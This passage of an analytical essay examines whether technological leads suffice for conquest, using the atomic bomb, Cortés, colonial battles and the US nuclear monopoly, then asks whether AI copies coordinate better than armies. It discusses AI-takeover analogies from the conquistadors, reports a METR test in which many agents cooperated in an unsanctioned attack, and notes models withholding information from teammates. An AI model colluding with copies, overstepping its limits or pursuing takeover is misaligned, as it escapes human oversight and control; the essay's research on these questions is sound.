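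Those bases were in the Mariana Islands, roughly 2,400 kilometres south of Japan. American forces captured the islands in the summer of 1944, after the navy had beaten the Japanese fleet sent to defend them. More than 5,000 Americans died in the campaign. In February 1945 the high command chose one of the islands, Tinian, as the base for the atomic bombers. Their crews then trained with "pumpkins", conventional bombs shaped like the Nagasaki weapon. Bad weather delayed the Hiroshima attack by several days, and the crew that bombed Nagasaki had set out to bomb another city, Kokura.

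Even with the same two bombs in the summer of 1943, the United States would have had no practical way to drop them on Japan, because the B-29 was not yet in combat and Japan still held the Marianas. The United States could use the bomb only after it had won the war at sea by other means.

### Was the bomb sufficient, necessary or merely quicker?

The bomb meets the three tests of decisiveness better than the Stinger or the V-2, but it was not sufficient. The United States had already destroyed Japan's navy, cut off its imports and burned most of its cities. Even after two atomic bombs and a Soviet invasion, the council and the cabinet remained divided, and the Emperor had to intervene twice. The bomb was insufficient because it depended on Japan already being beaten, not because it needed bombers and bases.

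This conclusion applies to the two bombs that the United States dropped, on an enemy that could not strike back in kind. A government with a hundred of them might have forced a much stronger country to surrender. Japan's surrender isn't evidence either way, because no government had that many at the time.

The bomb was probably not necessary either. Japan's defeat was certain without it, and Soviet entry into the war, combined with the blockade, would probably have brought surrender before an American landing, though Frank and Asada have reasons to doubt this. The case that the Nagasaki bomb was necessary is much weaker. News of it reached the council in the middle of an argument and changed nobody's position. Robert Maddox argues that without a second bomb the hardliners could have explained the first one away, but they held to their four conditions after both.

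The bombs probably brought the surrender forward. They strengthened the Emperor's wish to end the war and gave the army a way to accept defeat without blaming itself. If Bernstein and Hasegawa are right about what would have happened otherwise, the bombs shortened the war by at most about eleven weeks, the time between 15 August and the planned landing.

Hasegawa takes seriously an argument that the bombs did not shorten the war even by weeks. Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war, had wanted the Potsdam Proclamation to promise that Japan could keep a constitutional monarchy. Truman left out the promise and did not ask Stalin to sign, and Hasegawa thinks having the bomb let him do both. With the promise and Stalin's signature, Japan might have surrendered sooner. But Hasegawa concedes that the army would still have insisted on its other three conditions, so it is more likely that the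 bombs saved some weeks. Those weeks mattered a great deal because American bombers were still burning a city every day or so, the blockade was cutting off food, and people were dying across the parts of Asia that Japan still occupied.

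## Have large technological gaps ever been enough to conquer?

Biddle tested his theory on armies that fought with broadly the same kinds of weapons, and the atomic bombs of 1945 fell on Japan when it had already lost the war. Neither case shows what a technological lead can do when the other side has no hope of matching it. Some writers on AI look to colonial conquest instead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares a country that alone possessed superintelligence to the conquistadors, the Spanish adventurers who brought down the Aztec empire, as part of a wider argument about deterrence between states.

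### The fall of Tenochtitlan

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in the spring of 1519 with about 500 soldiers, a few cannon and some 15 horses. Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, stood on an island in a lake and had at least 200,000 inhabitants. Cortés took it in August 1521.

In *Burying the White Gods* (2003), the historian Camilla Townsend argues that technology decided the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs. She describes how Spanish crossbow bolts and bullets went through the Aztecs' cotton armour, while the Spaniards' metal armour stopped most arrows. Three horses could save the Spaniards in a desperate fight, and on open ground 200 Spaniards could hold off a far larger force. By Cortés's account, one campaign went on for weeks before a Spaniard died.

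The Spaniards lost inside Tenochtitlan with the same weapons. Cortés had entered the city in November 1519 as the guest of its ruler, Moctezuma, and later took him prisoner. In the spring of 1520 the governor of Cuba sent a larger force under Pánfilo de Narváez to arrest Cortés. Cortés defeated it, took over its men and returned to the capital with about 1,300 soldiers, more than twice as many as he had landed with. The Aztecs then rose against him, stopped supplying food and trapped his army in a palace. When the Spaniards fled along the causeways at night, they lost between 400 and 600 men, by Townsend's figures, and at least 1,000 of their allies.

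Those allies came mainly from Tlaxcala, an independent state surrounded by Aztec territory. By the following spring there were many more of them. On 28 April 1521 Cortés counted 86 horsemen, 118 crossbowmen and gunners, some 700 foot soldiers and 18 guns. Estimates of the number of allied warriors range from 50,000 to 200,000, so Spaniards made up less than 2% of the army. Cortés also had 13 small sailing ships, built for the lake, which sank Aztec canoes and helped him cut off the city.

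Townsend accepts that the Spaniards would have starved or been overwhelmed without allies, but thinks technology kept the allies loyal. The Tlaxcalans first fought Cortés and made peace after he had burned more than ten of their villages. Seven ships brought men and supplies in mid-1520, and three more came early in 1521. During the siege the Aztecs captured and sacrificed about 40 Spaniards, and many allies went home. Cortés reports their return immediately after the arrival of another ship with powder and crossbows.

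This is a good argument, but it relies heavily on letters in which Cortés was justifying himself to his king, and he had little reason to dwell on what the Tlaxcalans wanted. Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, reviews eight recent books that reject the old question of how a handful of Spaniards beat an empire. One of them, by Stefan Rinke, treats the siege as the climax of a larger war among the peoples of the region, some of whom joined the Spaniards because they found the Spaniards useful. The two accounts fit together fairly well, because Spanish weapons made the newcomers valuable allies and people who hated the Aztecs wanted such allies.

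Townsend goes further, arguing that some Spanish expedition was bound to conquer the Aztecs eventually. Nobody can test that, but Narváez's later failure in Florida shows that steel and horses did not guarantee success against every opponent. In 1528 he marched inland with about 300 men, lost contact with his ships, and found no empire whose resentful subjects he could recruit. Only four of the men who went inland survived.

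Smallpox makes it harder to judge how much technology contributed to the conquest of Mexico. The disease arrived with Narváez's expedition in 1520 and took about five months to reach Tenochtitlan, according to *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention*, a review of past epidemics. It therefore reached the city after the Aztecs had expelled the Spaniards but before the siege. The review names two leaders, Cuitláhuac and Maxixcatl, whose deaths from smallpox made the conquest easier. Cuitláhuac was an Aztec ruler, but Maxixcatl governed part of Tlaxcala and had backed the alliance with Cortés.

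Scholars also disagree about how many people died. *Megadrought and Megadeath in 16th Century Mexico* (Acuna-Soto, Stahle and colleagues, 2002) puts the toll at 5 to 8 million. According to *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe* (McCaa, 1994), the historian Francis Brooks thought the outbreak was mild, like those in Europe at the time. Even if 5 to 8 million died, comparing 1520 with 1521 can't show how much the disease contributed to Cortés's victory, because in 1521 he also had far more allies, and ships on the lake.

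The Aztecs adapted quickly to the Spanish weapons and tactics they saw. They made longer spears to use against horsemen, steered their canoes in zigzags to spoil the gunners' aim, and lured two Spanish ships into shallow water. But they could not copy the system behind the weapons. When they captured a cannon, they had no powder for it and nobody trained to fire it, so they sank it in the lake. They also could not reach Spain, while ships and printed reports were already carrying news of Mexico around Europe.

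### Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque as precedents

In a 2020 essay, Daniel Kokotajlo, who studies the future of AI, used the examples of Cortés and two of his contemporaries to argue that a small force can sometimes take over a large region without an enormous technological lead. He was responding to people who thought an AI would need to be stronger than the rest of the world combined to take over.

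His second case is Francisco Pizarro, who entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, just after an epidemic and during a civil war. Pizarro seized the emperor at a meeting, and the Spaniards then ruled through puppets. The third is Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander who set out to control Indian Ocean trade by capturing its main ports. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and some of his enemies had more cannon than he did. Neither an epidemic nor a civil war helped him. He took and held Goa and Malacca, but his 1513 attack on Aden, the port guarding the Red Sea, failed, so Kokotajlo overstates his success in writing that he had completed his plan by that year.

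Kokotajlo then applies something close to the test of sufficiency by imagining that Cortés had given all his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them to use it and left. He doubts that they would have conquered Mexico, so he concludes that the conquistadors must have had something besides technology. He guesses that it was skill in strategy and diplomacy, which they had gained from earlier conquests and which their victims had no chance to learn.

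Experience probably did help, since Pizarro's capture of the emperor followed Cortés's example. But the thought experiment also removes the ships, so the 500 warriors would have run out of powder and received no more horses, crossbows or men. Kokotajlo stresses that the conquests happened with little support from home. The support was small compared with Spain's whole strength, but ten shiploads were a great deal to an army of 900.

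In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo called military takeover "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". Each victory brings allies who can fight in the next battle, so the conqueror never has to defeat everyone at once. He pointed out that 98% of Cortés's army was native and that the Aztecs nearly wiped out the Spaniards several times. This account is nearly the opposite of the single-weapon claim, which people often cite the conquistadors to support.

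Historians such as Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, deny that a few outnumbered Spaniards quickly brought down great empires. According to ICT News, Restall argues that the Spanish needed decades to control even the core areas of Mexico and Peru, and that revolts continued into modern times. By Kokotajlo's own account, Spanish control of Peru was not complete until 1572, forty years after Pizarro arrived. Times Higher Education's *Heroics of social climbing cowboys* (2004) criticized Restall for sometimes attacking straw men, but the comparison with superintelligence suggests that some people still believe this myth.

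The objections weaken Kokotajlo's claim about speed more than his main point. The Tlaxcalans and their neighbours did most of the fighting against the Aztecs, but the Spaniards, who made up less than 2% of the coalition, came to dominate their allies and rule Mexico, in breach of the treaties they had signed. Kokotajlo tentatively suggests that disease helped them. That is plausible, because epidemics kept killing their allies while the Spaniards were largely immune and more Spaniards kept arriving by sea.

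### Omdurman and Isandlwana

By the late 19th century the gap in weapons was much wider. On 2 September 1898, at Omdurman on the Nile, General Herbert Kitchener's Anglo-Egyptian army of about 26,000 fought some 50,000 followers of the Khalifa, the ruler of an Islamic state in Sudan. Kitchener's army had magazine rifles and, including those on its river gunboats, 80 artillery pieces and 44 Maxim guns, the first fully automatic machine guns. It killed roughly 10,800 of the Khalifa's men and lost 48 of its own, a ratio of about 225 to 1.

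The Maxims only partly explain this result. The Khalifa's men attacked in daylight across open ground, although some of his commanders had wanted to attack at night. Biddle's idea of exposure describes the consequences well, even though the battle falls just before the period he studied. The charge of the 21st Lancers, a British cavalry regiment, also supports his idea. The regiment charged what looked like a few hundred men, found more than 2,000 hidden in a dry watercourse, and lost 21 dead in a couple of minutes, nearly half of Kitchener's total.

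Kitchener also had to get his army there. His engineers laid a railway across about 370 kilometres of the Nubian Desert, bypassing a great bend in the Nile, and then extended it south along the river. Trains carried food, ammunition and three gunboats, which were in sections to be assembled upstream of the worst rapids. The campaign took two and a half years. Winston Churchill, who rode with the Lancers, later credited the railway with the victory.

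An earlier expedition without that preparation failed. In 1883 an Egyptian force of about 10,000 under a British officer, William Hicks, marched into the Sudanese interior with rifles, artillery and machine guns. It ran short of water, and the followers of the Mahdi, the Khalifa's predecessor, surrounded it and killed all but a few hundred. Hicks's soldiers were badly trained and had little wish to be there. Kitchener's army was also about two-thirds Egyptian or Sudanese, but his officers had spent years training it.

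A better army than Hicks's lost at Isandlwana, in southern Africa. On 22 January 1879 about 20,000 Zulu warriors, armed mostly with spears and old muskets, attacked a British camp holding some 1,800 troops and their African auxiliaries. The defenders had modern breech-loading rifles and two light field guns. The Zulus killed more than 1,300 of them and lost perhaps 1,000 men or more.

The British commander, Lord Chelmsford, had taken about half his force to look for the Zulu army, which was hiding in a valley nearby. Nobody had dug trenches or drawn the wagons into a ring. The infantry went out to fight in a thin line well in front of the camp, and the Zulus got round both ends of it. Spreading out protects troops from artillery, but here it left gaps for an enemy who needed to come within arm's reach.

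That afternoon and night, about 150 men at the nearby post of Rorke's Drift held off 3,000 to 4,000 Zulus from behind walls of biscuit boxes and grain bags. Seventeen of the defenders died. The garrison had the same rifle as the men at Isandlwana, so the difference in technology can't explain why one group survived and the other did not.

Britain still won the war. It sent reinforcements, and in July a force of about 5,000 formed a hollow square with artillery and Gatling guns outside the Zulu capital, Ulundi. They broke the Zulu army in under an hour, with about a dozen British deaths. The Zulu kingdom could not replace its losses as easily as Britain could. Isandlwana is therefore good evidence that an army with superior weapons can lose a battle, but weak evidence that a poor kingdom could have held off an industrial empire for long.

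### The American nuclear monopoly

From July 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic weapons. It did not use them to conquer anyone, so the period is a test of how much a government can extract from others by having a weapon no one else has.

The American atomic arsenal was smaller than most people supposed. The United States had nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948, all stored as parts. A team of 39 needed about two days to assemble one. In 1948 only about 30 bombers could carry them, and all belonged to a single unit in New Mexico, so an attack on the Soviet Union would have depended on bases overseas. The American armed forces had also shrunk, from 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947.

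American leaders wanted Stalin to accept freely elected governments in Eastern Europe and international control of atomic energy on American terms. Secretary of State James Byrnes hoped the bomb would make the Soviet government easier to bargain with. At a conference in London in September 1945, Molotov jokingly asked Byrnes whether he had an atomic bomb in his pocket, and made no important concessions. The Soviet Union rejected the American plan for international control in 1946 and sped up its own bomb project. By 1948 communists governed Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia.

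In June 1948 Stalin blocked the land routes to West Berlin. President Truman sent B-29s to Britain as a warning, although none of them could carry an atomic bomb. Transport aircraft supplied the city until Stalin lifted the blockade the following May. Soviet forces did not shoot at the transports, perhaps partly because they feared the bomb. That fear may also have discouraged an attack on Western Europe, if Stalin ever considered one. The American atomic monopoly probably helped the United States keep what it already held, but not take territory the Red Army occupied.

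When only the United States had nuclear weapons, some people wanted it to use that advantage more aggressively. Hendrycks and colleagues write that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. But Russell mostly urged threatening war to make Stalin accept international control of nuclear weapons. Truman's government adopted neither idea.

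The United States might not have been able to defeat the Soviet Union even while it alone had atomic bombs. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated what would happen if every planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities succeeded. It expected up to 2.7 million deaths and a loss of 30 to 40% of Soviet industrial capacity, but it did not think this would make the Soviet Union surrender or seriously hinder its army from advancing into Western Europe. The committee included army and navy officers, who had reasons to doubt an air force plan, and nobody knows how Soviet leaders would have reacted. The American monopoly ended before the arsenal was large enough to take full advantage of it. The United States had more than 2,000 nuclear weapons by 1955, but the Soviet Union had its own by then.

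### What separated the successes from the failures

The size of the gap in weapons is a poor predictor of these results. The United States had the largest advantage but gained the least. Cortés succeeded and Narváez failed with much the same equipment, and the British lost at Isandlwana but held Rorke's Drift with similar weapons. A wide gap reduced the number of troops a conqueror needed, but Kitchener still brought 26,000.

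Supply is a better guide. Cortés and the British in Zululand both suffered disasters that would have finished an isolated force, but they received enough men and equipment to try again. Hicks and Narváez could not try again. Having supplies did not always prevent defeat, since Chelmsford's camp had plenty of ammunition in its wagons when the Zulus overran it. But a side that can replace a lost army has more chances to correct its mistakes.

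Local allies made up for small numbers, most of all in Mexico, where they were almost certainly necessary. But allies had their own aims, which could limit what a conqueror achieved, as the Americans found at Tora Bora in 2001. The Spaniards avoided this partly because they came out of the war stronger than their allies.

The stronger side's aims also mattered. Albuquerque wanted ports, and the Spaniards at first collected tribute through existing local rulers, so neither had to govern a whole society from the start. The United States wanted the Soviet government to give up territory that the Soviets considered vital, but was not willing to fight for it.

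None of these cases supports the claim that one overwhelming weapon is enough. The comparison between superintelligence and the conquistadors is still not reassuring, because Cortés brought only a small part of the system of soldiers, food, ships and information he needed. The Aztecs' enemies provided most of the rest.

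## Which limits on armies come from human coordination?

Cortés got most of the soldiers and food he needed from the Aztecs' enemies. Most attackers instead have to build their own military system from recruits who begin as strangers, and this is slow in large part because the recruits are human.

Coordination limits are the difficulties that would disappear if everyone in an army were replaced with copies of one soldier who never panics, knows at once whatever any other copy knows, and wants what the others want. The copies would still need fuel and face an enemy who reacts to what they do.

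### Training time

People learn to fight one at a time, and eventually they leave. Suppose conscripts serve for 12 months, need six of them to become useful, and join at a steady rate. At any moment only half of them know their job. If they serve for four years, seven-eighths do. In general,

trained share = (T − t) / T,

where T is the length of service and t is the time training takes. *Military Power* includes short conscript service among the obstacles to adopting the modern system. The formula leaves out a further cost, because crews and platoons also have to practise together. When a gunner leaves, the rest of the tank's crew must get used to a new one.

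The best evidence of what practice can do comes from the US Army's National Training Center in California, where visiting American units often lost to a resident force that played the enemy. The visitors came for a few weeks, while the residents fought one visiting unit after another. An armoured task force that had won in Iraq in 1991 lost badly there soon afterwards. *NTC Exercise* (Dupuy Institute, 2017) gives an observer's account of an exercise around 2000 in which a single reinforced company of experienced defenders faced two brigades, one armoured or mechanised and the other helicopter-borne. The helicopter brigade tried to land troops where the defenders were ready for them, lost several aircraft and had to stop.

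Biddle inferred from hundreds of these mock battles that superior technology is not enough to give an attacker very low losses, since the visiting units lost to a resident force with worse tanks, sights and navigation equipment. Eliot Cohen replied that the resident force refights the same battle on the same ground.

Cohen is right that some of the residents' success comes from local knowledge that a skilled army elsewhere might not have, such as which gullies will hide a tank and what visiting commanders tend to try. But the visitors had better equipment and still lost, so his objection doesn't show that better equipment is enough. Defenders in real wars also often know the ground better than their attackers.

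Both sides at the centre also belong to the same army, so they have similar recruits, pay and officers and the same government, which is rarely true in war. They differ mainly in how long they have practised together and how well they know the place. Each new soldier has to gain both kinds of experience from scratch, so the centre's results are good evidence for a coordination limit, though they don't separate the effects of the two kinds.

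### Initiative, fear and trust

The modern system depends on sergeants who choose their own routes and act without orders, so their superiors have to believe that the sergeants are competent and share their goals. According to *Military Power*, class, ethnic or cultural hierarchies can discourage officers from handing decisions to people they regard as inferior.

Overcoming fear in battle takes coordination as well as courage. One soldier among thirty adds little to the fire that keeps an enemy's head down, but shooting can reveal his position. Each soldier is therefore safer if he stays still while the others shoot, and if they all reason this way, nobody shoots and the enemy can kill them more easily. Armies use drill, leadership and loyalty within small groups to overcome this, with uneven results. The political scientist Caitlin Talmadge (2011) points out in *Explaining Military Effectiveness*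 that in 1991 some Iraqi units surrendered on contact while others in the same army fought.

Combined arms requires trust between people who may never have met. An infantryman who follows closely behind a barrage could be killed if gunners several kilometres away don't stop firing on time. The Iraqi Republican Guard could not coordinate its arms at 73 Easting. Its artillery failed to concentrate fire even on fixed points as American vehicles passed them. Its tanks and infantry counterattacked without scouting the American positions and with almost no smoke or covering fire.

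### Information and span of control

A commander can direct only a few subordinates closely, a limit known as the span of control, so large armies have many layers of command. If each commander directs s people, then L layers of command can control up to

N = s^L

soldiers. An army of 100,000 needs eight layers if each commander directs five people, but only five layers if each directs ten.

Each layer of command takes time to pass on a message and may get it wrong. If each layer hypothetically passed on a report correctly nine times in ten, the report would arrive intact 43% of the time after eight layers and 59% of the time after five. Armies send important reports by several routes, which reduces these errors. They could also use fewer layers, but then each commander would have more subordinates and less time for each.

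Some of the distortion is deliberate. An officer whose career depends on good news has a reason to soften bad news, and his superior may soften it further before passing it on. Good procedure can make up for some failures of communication. For example, a commander can agree with his forward posts to treat a missed radio check as a warning, so that he is alerted even if the observers are killed. The Iraqi commander at 73 Easting evidently either had no such arrangement or ignored the silence.

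Rivalry between services adds to these problems, because each service competes for money and prestige and has an incentive to buy the equipment it most wants. Mark Gilchrist, an Australian Army officer, argues in The Strategy Bridge's *Emergent Technology, Military Advantage, and the Character of Future War* that armed forces concentrate on individual platforms, such as aircraft and vehicles, and treat the networks that should connect them as secondary. He thinks the main challenge is to reshape large military bureaucracies so they can integrate new technology. Service rivalry is probably only one cause of this focus on platforms, since *Military Power* also blames industrial and bureaucratic incentives that favour hardware over training.

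Iran was an extreme example of rivalry. After the 1979 revolution it had both the Shah's regular army, parts of which the United States had trained, and new revolutionary forces. In the early battles of its war with Iraq (1980–88), the regular units fought with noticeably more tactical skill. But Talmadge finds that Iran's leaders gave the revolutionary forces the credit and never successfully integrated the two. For years Iran could not turn its larger economy and threefold advantage in population into victory.

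### Rulers who fear their own armies

Some of these failures are intentional. Talmadge (2018), in *Different Threats, Different Militaries*, asks why some states fail to build competent armies even when they have the money, people and technology. In earlier work on the problem, *Technology, Civil-Military Relations, and Warfare in the Developing World*, Biddle and Zirkle (1996) connected the use of technology in poorer countries to relations between governments and their armed forces.

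In her dissertation, Talmadge identifies four areas in which rulers shape an army's performance. Rulers who want it to fight well promote competent officers, insist on frequent and realistic training, let field commanders make decisions, and encourage units to share information. Other rulers promote officers for loyalty, restrict training, make decisions themselves while dividing command, and discourage officers from communicating.

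The second set of policies makes sense for a ruler who expects a coup. Officers who trust one another, can move large units quickly and are used to acting without permission are dangerous to their own government as well as to a foreign enemy. The ruler therefore has to choose between protection from other countries and safety from his own army.

*The Dictator's Army*, the book that grew out of this work, compares North with South Vietnam and Iran with Iraq. The two Vietnams are a useful pair because they had similar populations, levels of economic development and colonial histories, and neither was a democracy. South Vietnam also received enormous American aid, yet its army generally fought worse than the North's. Talmadge attributes this to how South Vietnam's leaders managed their army.

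South Vietnam's leaders had good reason to fear coups, because generals had overthrown and killed President Ngo Dinh Diem in 1963. One of his successors, Nguyen Van Thieu, feared that his vice-president and rival, Nguyen Cao Ky, would do the same to him. According to Sean Fear's *Saigon War Politics 1968–1975*, after the Tet Offensive of 1968 Thieu used accusations of poor performance as a pretext to replace Ky's supporters in the army with his own. *Understanding the Failure of the US Security Transfer during the Vietnam War* reports that Thieu's appointees used their positions for personal gain. American officials could do little about this, because they did not command South Vietnamese troops and feared that cutting off aid would alienate Thieu.

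The most revealing evidence comes from the South Vietnamese army's 1st Division. The army's leaders consistently ran it better than the other divisions, and Talmadge finds that it performed almost as well as North Vietnamese units in the war's major battles. It had the same government, society and foreign backer as the other divisions, so none of these can explain why they fought worse. But the leaders may have run it better because they trusted its officers more or because it was already good. The comparison also doesn't show that Thieu could have run every division this way and stayed in power.

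Political interference does not by itself weaken an army. Talmadge argues this against Samuel Huntington, who held in *The Soldier and the State* (1957) that rulers get a professional army by keeping it out of politics and letting it manage itself. In Talmadge's account, North Vietnam's leaders interfered as much as the South's, but in ways that improved the army. The German army fought well with great autonomy in the First World War and under Hitler's close control in the Second. Argentina's armed forces ran the country themselves under the junta, but this autonomy did not make them effective.

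Her argument has two limits. As she acknowledges, fighting well is not the same as winning. The Soviet Union fought badly against Finland in 1939–40 and still won. She also deliberately matched countries of similar wealth, so her cases can't show how much organisation matters when one side is far richer. A comparison of several hundred battles from 1898 to 1987 found that armies from richer, more developed countries regularly fought better than those from poorer ones. Economic development may itself make it easier to train soldiers and maintain equipment, but the pattern is a reason not to blame every defeat on frightened rulers.

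### Buying a weapon and adopting a method

A state can also fail to use new technology because it lacks the organisation the technology requires. In Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory (*The Diffusion of Military Power*, 2010), a state or armed group that adopts a military innovation needs enough money to buy or build the technology, and an organisation that can change how it recruits, trains or operates. The more money or organisational change an innovation requires, the fewer states and groups adopt it and the more slowly it spreads. Those that can't adopt it may look for an alternative, such as an alliance.

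The theory explains why a technological lead sometimes lasts after everyone knows how the technology works. If adopting the technology mainly requires money, rich rivals can catch up quickly. If it mainly requires reorganisation, a rich state may fall behind because its officers would lose status or its training system would have to change.

Horowitz examines aircraft carriers, battle fleets, nuclear weapons and suicide terrorism. Suicide terrorism is a useful test because it costs little, so an established group that doesn't adopt it must have a reason other than money. Organisational capacity is hard to measure. Horowitz uses a terrorist group's age, on the theory that older groups are more rigid. Critics writing in H-Diplo/ISSF, an academic forum on diplomatic history and security, argue that age doesn't fit the management research behind his theory and that size would be a better measure.

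An analyst without an independent measure of flexibility may take a group's failure to adopt the method as evidence that it was inflexible. The explanation would then be circular, which was Cohen's complaint about Biddle's use of "modern". Horowitz avoids this by choosing a measure he can observe in advance, even if it is the wrong one.

### Three kinds of limit

Nearly every part of an integrated system faces all three kinds of limit, so the table sorts the reasons each part is difficult.

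| Part of the system | Human coordination | Physical limits | Limits set by the opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctrine and tactics | Fear, distrust between arms, reluctance to delegate | Terrain, weapon range | Countermeasures, surprise |
| Training | People learn separately and eventually leave | Fuel, ammunition and space for exercises | New methods that make old lessons obsolete |
| Logistics | Inaccurate requests, competition between units | Distance, roads, shipping | Attacks on supply routes |
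| Production | Rivalry between services over what to build | Materials, energy, factory capacity | Blockade, bombing |
| Intelligence | Reports that people delay, soften or withhold | Sensor range, weather | Concealment, deception |
| Command | Span of control, rulers' fear of coups | Radio range and capacity | Jamming, attacks on headquarters |

Only the limits in the first column would disappear if copies of one ideal soldier replaced the whole army. Whether AI systems could come close to that ideal is a separate question.

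Some of the sorting is debatable. Fear appears in the first column because it keeps soldiers from acting together, but the enemy causes it on purpose, and some soldiers who surrender have correctly judged that they are about to lose. Span of control depends partly on human attention, but any commander, human or not, needs time to receive reports and send orders over a radio link with limited capacity.

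Friction is the hardest limit to classify because only some of it comes from people. Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general whose *On War* appeared in 1832, used the word for the countless small difficulties that make real war harder than war on paper. He wrote that a battalion is made up of individuals, and that the least important of them can delay it. Other examples concern the weather, such as fog that hides the enemy or rain that keeps a battalion from arriving on time. The ideal soldiers would avoid the friction that people cause, but bad weather would still slow them down.

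Many soldiers would object to dividing friction up like this. The Strategy Bridge presents chaos, friction and chance as things that will continue to define war, whatever technology armies adopt. On this view, friction comes from doing many dangerous, interdependent things at once while an enemy tries to stop you, so better coordination would not remove it. Clausewitz gives this view some support, since he also wrote about danger and unreliable information.

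But friction need not affect both sides equally. Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts attributed the coalition's low losses in the Gulf War to differences in friction and battlefield awareness, an explanation Biddle rejected. If Mahnken and Watts were even partly right, the Iraqis suffered far more friction than the coalition, so an army can reduce its own friction even if it can't eliminate it.

Chance, too, comes only partly from poor coordination. Much of what looks like bad luck to a commander happens because someone on his own side had information and did not pass it on. Better coordination would prevent this, but not faulty shells, sudden storms, or an enemy who acts unpredictably on purpose.

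## Do AI systems coordinate better than human organisations?

Copies of one AI model come closer than any group of people can to an imaginary army of identical soldiers who never panic and share all their knowledge. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 have begun to show how well AI systems work together, but most involved office or software tasks, and most compared a team of AI systems with a single one rather than with a human team.

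### Why copies might coordinate better

The clearest advantage of AI systems is in training. A conscript army always has some soldiers in training, and its trained soldiers eventually leave. A company trains an AI model once, every copy starts with the same skills, and no copy's service has to end. If one copy found a better way to clear a trench, its operators could add the method to every other copy's instructions, whereas an army has to teach it to each platoon.

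Copies of an AI system also have less reason than soldiers to hold back in a fight. A copy that steers a vehicle remotely risks only the vehicle. If all the copies pursue the same goal, none gains by leaving the fighting to the others.

An AI system can also read hundreds of reports in the time an officer takes to read one, so each commander could direct more subordinates. If each directed 50 instead of five, an army of 100,000 would need three layers of command instead of eight. If each layer passed a report on correctly nine times in ten, the report would arrive intact 73% of the time instead of 43%.

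Finally, operators can add copies as quickly as they can find computers to run them, and the copies can work day and night.

AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps) can also cooperate without orders. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in August 2026 that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had cooperated in an unsanctioned attack during a test. A government that feared this would have much the same reason to divide and restrict its AI systems as a dictator has with his generals. A superintelligence that commanded its own copies would avoid this problem only if it could trust them.

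### Why they might not

Copies are likely to make the same mistakes, which makes them poor at checking one another. Suppose two reviewers each miss a flaw with probability p, and let r be the correlation between their misses. Both miss the flaw with probability

p² + r × p × (1 − p).

If two reviewers each miss 10% of flaws and their mistakes are uncorrelated (r = 0), both miss only 1% of flaws. If r is 0.8, both miss 8.2%, so the second reviewer adds very little.

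Even models from different companies often make the same errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of three leading companies' models on 568 yes-or-no questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Some of that correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong, and some answers may have been in the models' training data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among larger models and among models from the same company. Copies of one model are the extreme case, so a trick that deceives one copy will probably deceive the rest, and an enemy who captured a copy could practise deceiving it.

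*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) notes that similar agents may react to the same news in the same way at the same time and pass errors through a network.

Copies of an AI system begin to know different things as soon as they do different jobs. A copy watching a wood and a copy running a fuel depot have the same skills but have seen different things. They have to tell each other what they have seen, and a message leaves out most of it.

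AI systems also depend on communications and computing power. The largest models run in data centres, so a system at the front needs either a radio link or a smaller model on board. Ukraine's drones became easier to shoot down when their use of a satellite service was limited, although the drones themselves had not changed.

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that central planners could never gather everything people know about their own circumstances. A sergeant may know which bridge is rotten or which gully floods. A copy of an AI system could also learn this by being there, but its operators couldn't give it that knowledge in advance.

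### Experiments with teams of agents

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined seven popular systems that divide work among several agents built on language models (AI models trained mainly on text). The systems failed on between 41% and 87% of their tasks. Human experts read records of the work and identified 14 kinds of failure, which the paper's later version sorts into faults in the system's design, misunderstandings between agents, and poor checking of the result. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) observes that such failures often mirror those of human teams but can be more common. The models that Cemri and colleagues used are now well out of date.

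*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 652 programming tasks. In each task, two agents had to add different features to the same program, which often required changes to the same code. Pairs using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of tasks, around half the rate of a single agent that built both features. The agents could message each other at any time, which reduced direct clashes between their changes but didn't raise their success rate, because the messages were often vague, late or wrong, and agents broke their promises.

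A cleaner measure of coordination comes from Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*. They chose 32 tasks that one agent could easily do alone, and then gave each of two copies half of the information. The loss from working together is

tax = score of one agent with all the information − score of the pair.

Researchers compared how 11 models scored alone and how two copies of each scored together, with 50 attempts at each task. The weakest models lost about half of their solo score when paired. The loss shrank steadily as models became more capable, but even the best models lost something. Failing pairs typically invented facts, did not ask for missing information, did not combine what the two copies knew, or accepted an answer without checking it. Adding a few instructions aimed at these faults recovered a substantial part of the loss.

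Other studies do not find that more capable models cooperate better. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026), agents lost nothing by helping each other, and every agent had instructions to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Several capable models withheld information even though they gained nothing by doing so. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), teams scored only about 6%, and larger models were not reliably better.

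These results conflict less than they seem to, because Sun and colleagues tested whether copies could combine information, while Yadav and colleagues also tested whether they would share it. In Yadav and colleagues' experiment, clear procedures roughly doubled the performance of the less competent models, and small rewards for sharing helped models that had withheld information. This suggests that much of the problem comes from how developers train and instruct these models, and that later models may not have it.

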